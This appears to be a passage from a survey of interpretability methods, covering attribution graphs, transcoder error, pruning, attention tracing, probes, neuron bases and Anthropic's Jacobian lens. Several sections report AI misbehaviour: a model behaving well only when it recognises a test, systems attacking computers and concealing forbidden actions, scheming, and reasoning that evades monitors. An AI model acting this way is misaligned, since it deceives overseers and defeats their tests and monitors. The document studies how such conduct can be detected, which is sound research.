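A graph can score highly, meaning that little of the influence comes from error, without being faithful or understandable. A cross-layer transcoder can score well by skipping steps that the model performs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into latents at the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it can't show the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, as Ameisen and colleagues saw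 in the per-layer graph. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph omits part of the mechanism despite its better score.

More active latents also help raise the replacement score. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, the JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction, with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 32 percent against 27 percent for the best design, but came second on replacement. They attribute that ranking to its 452 active latents per token, compared with 360 for the best design. At the extreme, researchers can use the MLP's own neurons as nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph with all the neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph omits nothing, but it is too large to read. When the paper compared graphs at the same sparsity, with 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope's transcoders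 scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

The use of absolute values may also favour latents. Suppose a node receives 5 from one latent, −5 from another and 1 from an error node. The latents cancel out, so the error node supplies the whole net input, yet its share of the absolute total is only 1/11. Each latent's contribution is counted separately, whereas an error node makes a single contribution to each target, so opposing signals inside it cancel before the absolute value is taken.

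### Removing the error nodes

Removing error nodes tests more directly whether they matter. If they held only noise, the model should work about as well without them. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder, left out the error nodes, and let the attention patterns change in response. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The original had answered all of these prompts correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the result.

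In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already separated the effects of different kinds of error. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, and treated both the latents and the SAE errors, which accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance, as parts of the model. To find circuits for subject–verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", they estimated each node's effect from gradients, kept the nodes above a threshold, and mean-ablated the rest.

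Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But some of those fewer than 100 nodes were error nodes, each of which holds a whole vector, so counting each as one node makes the circuit look smaller than it is. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors, performance fell severely, and adding more latents couldn't restore it. Removing the MLP and attention errors lowered it less. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with another method of estimating effects.

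The difference makes sense because an MLP error affects only what one MLP adds to the residual stream, while a residual-stream error includes whatever the SAE missed from all earlier layers. The error nodes in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs are MLP errors, so the most damaging result doesn't apply to them directly.

The latents were necessary too. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even when Marks and colleagues left every error in place. The model therefore needs the errors to do the task well, but they aren't enough on their own. The circuit that they labelled by hand, for agreement across a clause such as "that the managers like", was kept to 86 nodes so that the diagram was readable, but it retained 21 percent of the model's performance.

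### Making the errors smaller

Recent work on transcoders has mostly tried to shrink the error nodes rather than interpret what they contain. Zhuo and colleagues found that the middle layers of Qwen3 are the hardest to reproduce. With ten active latents in every layer, over 40 percent of the variance was unexplained in layers 15 to 19, compared with under 4 percent in the last layer. Their best design selects 360 active latents across all layers instead of ten in each, which moves some of them to the middle. This reduced the unexplained variance in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

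Larger transcoders also reduce the error, but slowly. Doubling the number of latents reduced the average FVU by about 11 percent of its value. If that trend continued, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many latents. This estimate may be too low, because Zhuo and colleagues measured the trend over only a fourfold range of sizes, and SAE errors have tended to level off in larger dictionaries.

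Draye and colleagues tried training transcoders to maximise the replacement score directly, but found the results unstable and noisy, so they still train on reconstruction error.

### What pruning removes

A full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. By default, Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the number of connections about 500-fold. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep graphs manageable. Pruning is still standard, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses thresholds of 80 percent for latents and 95 percent for connections.

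The table shows the effect on one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. These completeness scores count pruned nodes as error.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17, an average of slightly less than 0.001 per node removed, so none of the 181 nodes would seem worth keeping on its own. Gao and Gao had the same difficulty with attention heads, although here the completeness score at least measures the total loss.

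Influence on the output also isn't a reliable guide to what decides between two answers. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". In the Qwen3 models, latents for the planned word carried only a small share of the total influence, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest passes through latents that promote "a" and "an" alike. But ablating the planning latents made the models less likely to choose "an", and strengthening them on prompts where the models had failed made "an" more likely.

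After pruning, researchers usually group related latents and draw a still simpler diagram. Ameisen and colleagues don't score these diagrams because the diagrams deliberately leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as latents that recognise a maths problem. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) scores one such diagram, which explains how Gemma 2 2B completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person selected 21 latents for it, which gave a replacement score of 0.30 and a completeness score of 0.70. The paper's automatic method selected 458 latents and scored 0.53 and 0.83.

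The small selection still worked well in an intervention. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about cities in the other 49 states, suppressed the latents for the original city, state and capital, and strengthened latents from the Dallas graph. The table shows how often the model then answered "Austin".

| Latents strengthened | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Chosen by a person | 38 |
| Chosen by the automatic method | 40 |
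| Most influential in the graph | 6 |
| Random | 0 |

A few latents selected for their meaning can thus control an answer better than those with the most influence. This is good evidence that the diagram identifies a real mechanism, but it doesn't show that the diagram is complete, because Birardi and Paulo amplified the latents strongly and counted a swap as successful if any of several combinations worked. The automatic method also did much worse on some other subjects, redirecting only 19 percent of answers about painters' first names.

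### Why the model attends where it does

The two scores don't count omissions that come from frozen attention. The graph shows what information moves between tokens, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again. The model continues with "Sally", and the graph links this output to the earlier "Sally" token. It doesn't show how the model found that token, which is the interesting part, and this step would be missing even if all the error nodes were zero.

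The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. Before an attention head converts its scores into weights, the score between two positions is

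$$\text{score} = x_q^\top W x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that is looking, $x_k$ is the stream at the position it might attend to, and $W$ is a matrix belonging to the head. If an SAE describes each stream as a sum of latents plus an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents, one from each position, with further terms for the errors. With 100 active latents at each position, there would be 10,000 pairs for each head, which researchers can rank by size.

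In the "Aunt Sally" example, one of the largest pairs had latents for an aunt's or uncle's name at both positions. The relevant heads also attended to names in general. When Kamath and colleagues stopped these heads from matching the aunt-or-uncle latents at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This required changing 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

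For the multiple-choice question, researchers found heads that attend to latents marking a correct answer. Weakening these latents at the right option and strengthening them at a wrong one changed the model's choice.

This approach has drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream because the alternatives they tried accumulated so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs. With these SAEs, contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the particular prompt. The errors are also now in the residual stream, where Marks and colleagues found that removing them did the most harm. And because positions compete for an attention head's weight, explaining why the head attended to one token may require knowing why it ignored the others. Researchers still have to find those inhibitory effects by manual inspection.

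Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead look for small subspaces in which a match between the two positions produces a high attention score. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changed the model itself, training GPT-2 further so that its heads attended to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90 percent of the attribution between latents then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. But the resulting graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may have done the same work in a more spread-out way.

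Many researchers still freeze attention. Draye and colleagues do so in their software and list attention as an important next step. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, also treats attention weights as constants.

### Latents that stayed silent

A standard graph contains only active latents, so it can't explain an answer that depends on a latent being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar people and facts suppress them. If the model invents a fact about someone it doesn't know, this may be because something wrongly suppressed the "can't answer" latents. Those latents would then have an activation of zero and not appear in the graph.

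Researchers can add an inactive latent to the graph by hand if they already suspect it matters. Ameisen and colleagues found such latents by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name such as Michael Jordan and one with an unknown name such as Michael Batkin. They focused on latents that were active on at least one prompt in each pair, which let them find latents that were inactive on the other. Without this comparison, they would have had to search through tens of millions of inactive latents.

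### Prompts without a usable graph

Error nodes dominate the attribution graphs for some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes. Since error nodes have no inputs, the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They weren't surprised, because the prompt was unlike the text the transcoder usually handles. Researchers who investigate unusual attacks are likely to have the same problem.

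Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper about Claude 3.5 Haiku, that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This informal estimate predates the work on attention. They add that their published cases are successes, a biased sample shaped by what the tools can detect, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

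The missing cases also make it hard to tell how common a mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model often plans a rhyme before it writes the line, and they found latents for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no latent for the word.

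## Tests on practical tasks, and the case for selective study

Someone who wants to catch a model lying may not care that an SAE leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, as long as the part it explains is enough to catch the lie. Tests on practical tasks show more directly than reconstruction error whether that part is enough.

### Locating a carried digit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. Its four tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. They chose the first two because researchers had already studied them heavily, and included two less-studied tasks because methods tuned on familiar ones may not work elsewhere. GPT-2 small, a popular subject in this field, got 92 percent of the indirect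 objects right but no more than 9 percent of the answers on any other task.

Half of the benchmark tests whether researchers can find where a model stores a causal variable, an intermediate quantity in a proposed account of how the model does the task. In 12 + 9, one such variable is whether to carry a 1. A researcher proposes which part of an activation holds the variable, then patches in that part's value from another sum, such as 12 + 5, where nothing is carried. The proposed location passes the test if the model now answers 11, which is what 12 + 9 gives without the carry.

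The methods divide up the activation differently. One uses the activation's ordinary coordinates, another uses SAE latents, and a third, distributed alignment search, uses training examples to look for directions whose replacement has the predicted effect. This supervised search did best, and SAE latents did no better than the ordinary coordinates.

The supervised search succeeded on the same activations, so they contained at least some of the information that the latents failed to isolate. That information might be in the reconstruction error, or spread over several latents that also represent other things. The comparison doesn't show which. It also favours the supervised method, which, unlike the SAEs, learned from examples of the variable it had to locate. A flexible search can even find a direction that controls the answer but that the model doesn't normally use.

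The other half of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. Let $m$ be the logit difference, $N$ the full model, $\emptyset$ the model with everything ablated, and $C_k$ the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the connections. Then

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

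The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards finding components that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the full model, so a low CMD also requires finding the components that hurt. A circuit with $f = 1.3$ counts as 1.3 towards CPR but as an error of 0.3 in CMD. Gao and Gao's circuit of 189 heads produced a larger margin than the full model because it left out heads that lower the margin, so it would score well on CPR but badly on CMD.

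Methods that estimate each component's effect and methods that learn which components to keep did best on this half. But both integrals weight all values of $k$ equally, so circuits with at most a tenth of the connections, the only ones small enough for a person to read, make up just a tenth of the range.

### Probes on latents and on full activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to detect harmful requests. Latents are computed from the activations, so they contain no information that the activations lack. They could still be easier to learn from, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents might ignore accidental patterns in its training data that a probe on the full activations would pick up.

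Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that probes on a few SAE latents would generalise better to unfamiliar data. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). After spending much of 2024 on SAEs, the team made them a lower priority.

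These results don't show how much information SAEs lose. A probe limited to a few latents can fail because the SAE dropped the relevant signal, or because the signal is spread over other latents. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training another probe on the SAE's full reconstruction. If this probe performs as well as one trained on the original activation, the SAE kept the information, and limiting the first probe to a few latents lost it. If it performs worse, some of the information is probably in the reconstruction error.

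Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, instead picked single neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without labelled training examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as trained classifiers. Steering the model's behaviour with them worked about as well as trained methods. A neuron can evidently be useful for steering a behaviour even when much of the information about whether that behaviour is present is elsewhere in the model.

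SAEs have done better when researchers didn't know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues credit them with helping to reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with extracting a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. They consider SAEs powerful for this kind of discovery, but think that once researchers know what they want to study, building a dataset for it is better.

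### When a small part is enough

Selective study has worked well in other sciences. In the 1940s and 1950s, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve impulses travel by studying one nerve fibre in the squid. They chose it purely for convenience, because it was unusually large and they could get an electrode inside, but the mechanism they found turned out to be common to nerve cells in many animals. Researchers in every science draw conclusions from samples because they can't examine everything.

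A single finding can also expose a fault. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

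Lindsey's team had a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Researchers have to check that such an intervention reveals behaviour the tests had suppressed and doesn't cause new misbehaviour, but they can do this without explaining the rest of the model.

A complete explanation of a model may also be unattainable. Nanda and colleagues list several obstacles, including features spread across layers, self-repair after ablations, and persistent SAE errors. Models now also write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns, so explaining how a model produced one token covers very little of what it does. If researchers can't get a complete explanation, comparing partial ones with it won't help them much in deciding what to study.

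### How far the strongest activations go

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for concentrating on strong activations. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those blocks on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They report that the model depends most on the strongest activations, and that short descriptions predict those activations best.

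According to Tigges and colleagues, a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This is the best defence of selecting by strength, but it doesn't justify reading only a neuron's top examples. In a sample of a million tokens, each of those two ranges contains 30,000, so someone who reads the top twenty sees less than a thousandth of the upper range.

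The 2.9 percent increase in loss is also an average over tokens. If the loss started at 2 nats, it would rise by 0.058 nats. That could happen if every token became slightly harder to predict, or if one token in a hundred became about 330 times less probable while the rest stayed the same.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the result holds in other models. The study covered 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons rose in every family of ordinary models, meaning those that aren't mixtures of experts.

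| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Tigges and colleagues also left intact a block of neurons that processes every token. With those neurons included, inneratom-ai calculates that they kept about 18 percent of the active neurons, not 7.8 percent. Most of these models' predictive performance depends on the strongest activations, but there are far too many of them to study by hand, so researchers still have to choose among them.

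### Why absence requires coverage

The squid, the hidden misbehaviour of Sonnet 4.5 and the strong activations all support claims that something exists or has an effect. To show that something is absent, such as a hidden goal or a special response to a password, researchers have to rule out every place in the model where it could be.

Random sampling helps researchers find only common kinds of components. If they drew 300 neurons at random and found that none took part in deception, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the model's neurons do. In a model with four million neurons, almost 40,000 could still be involved. This calculation also requires a random sample, whereas the usual selection rules favour components that are strong, easy to describe and rarely active.

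Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, takes a more relaxed view of such gaps. In the introduction to a July 2025 interview, Wiblin sums up the idea that detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should be enough to get by, if other techniques fill in the gaps. But missing a concept occasionally has very different consequences from never detecting it. If a tool detects a concept nine times out of ten, and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses three uses in a row is one in a thousand. If the concept is among the 10 percent that the tool can't detect at all, watching for longer doesn't help.

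That 10 percent is unlikely to be a random tenth of the model's concepts. Tools that all depend on sparse, strong signals will tend to miss the same things, so combining them will add less protection than their number suggests. Techniques that miss different things, such as behavioural tests, are more useful, though Sonnet 4.5's score of 0 percent shows that behavioural tests can also give false reassurance. Even the 8 percent was probably too low, since subtracting the direction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

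*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum post with excerpts from the interview, quotes Nanda as seeing no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give robust guarantees of safety. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers should keep working towards such guarantees or settle for tools that catch some faults.

### Two teams change course

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues give two main reasons. They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own. Models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying for its own sake, such as scheming and recognising when they are being tested, and most existing techniques worked poorly on it.

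They now start from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then choose a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. They try simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop more complicated methods only if those fail. They aim to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks, then look for a task that could confirm what they found.

The team's experience with SAEs explains much of this. In 2024 they measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and in hindsight they couldn't say what a lower error meant or how low it needed to be. They want to judge reverse engineering by its results on tasks as well. This fixes a problem with reconstruction error, which counts everything that is missing whether or not it matters. But a task score doesn't reflect an omission unless the task depends on it.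 Nanda and colleagues similarly warn that a lie detector that reacts only when a model openly reasons "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

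Lindsey justifies the change by pointing to the current needs of safety work. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Models may also be getting harder to monitor from outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations directly.

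Selective study suits the investigation of a known incident, because researchers know what happened and one well-tested cause may be enough. Monitoring is harder, because the absence of an alarm is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have detected the problem. The move to near-term work therefore makes the coverage problem more pressing.

### Researchers who still want complete accounts

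Some researchers object to choosing work by its foreseeable benefits. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Nanda and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps and that feedback at each step makes research faster.

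*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the pragmatic approach requires interpretability research to beat simpler methods on the same tasks, even though it needs resources that those methods don't. The essay argues that only work that beats them will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. This is a fair worry about long projects, but some tasks do measure understanding. In one that Nanda and colleagues recommend, researchers have to find a model's hidden goal.

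Many people still support seeking complete accounts of models. *Reverse engineering*, part of a 2025 review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on the problem full time. It names, among others, Bushnaq and Braun, who helped break a small model's weights into simple pieces.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study whole networks through their neurons. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that about 90 percent of these halves have one main job and only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata adds that the number depends on how many weak activations one counts, so even this case for studying whole networks relies partly on a decision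 about what to leave out.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1 percent of the time or less in the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. If these results hold more widely, researchers could still interpret computation spread across many neurons, as long as they look at the whole group.

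### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's newer work selects parts of an activation by what they could lead the model to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and others, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns the residual stream in the middle of a model into a ranked list of words.

To build the lens for layer $\ell$, they measured how a tiny change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ at one position would change the stream after the last layer, at that position and all later ones. For each prompt, the answer is a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian. They averaged these matrices over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix $J_\ell$, then applied the model's usual conversion to token probabilities:

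$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the final normalisation, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The averaging identifies what an activation tends to make the model output across many contexts, including much later in the text, rather than its effect in one sentence.

Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. They use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that such a small set can reproduce. This part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance, so researchers who chose what to study by variance would probably have passed over it.

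The lens readout contains much of what the models reason with. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its lens readout includes "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

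To check that the lens had found something special, Gurnee and colleagues also located the unspoken concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they also held the J-space fixed, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 percent, so most of its effect had passed through the J-space later in the computation.

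### What the lens leaves dark

The same paper gives an unusually clear example of what this rule misses. The researchers showed the model a passage with lines of roughly equal length and gave it three tasks. For each task, they swapped the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Numbers in the lens readout | Effect of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
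| Continue the passage with the same line width | None | None |
| Say how long the lines are | At 20 positions | Answer changes from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | Answer changes from F to S |

The model broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but the lens showed no sign of this until a question required the number. The same pattern appeared across 11 passages. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't using some information.

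The reverse can also happen. When the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout, but replacing it with "French" didn't stop the model from writing fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports explicit reports and flexible reasoning, while routine processing can go on without it. They can't yet predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space. This is a serious gap for safety work, because a harmful habit that training had made routine might not appear in the lens.

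A training experiment gives a rough idea of how much the lens can miss. Researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted, then tested its honesty without interruptions. On one benchmark, training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 lens directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those directions. On a second benchmark, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 such directions raised it to 0.23, but also raised the untrained model's score to 0.48. About three quarters of the gap between the trained and untrained models remained, so most of this improvement came from something outside the chosen directions.

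The design of the lens explains some of these limits. It has a direction only for concepts that are a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they fit together, and some readouts can't be interpreted. Little appears in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model or the lens is responsible. Averaging also hides some directions. If a direction makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens won't show it, even if each answer depends heavily on it. The dense latents whose topic changes from text to text could be directions like this.

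*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, accepts the main findings and predicts that the lens will be a useful but limited tool for tasks such as generating hypotheses about strange behaviour during audits. This is a sensible use for a selective method because researchers can then test the hypotheses by other means.

In October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in a short update from Anthropic. In the original lens, some token positions contribute very noisy slopes to the average, so the new lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and combines them with learned weights. It also calculates the slopes differently and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

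In practice, the learned weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. This removes noise, but it could also remove contexts in which the model uses a concept that has no convenient name. The J++ lens is still a single linear map from each layer to the vocabulary, so a better average won't supply a word for a concept if the vocabulary has none.
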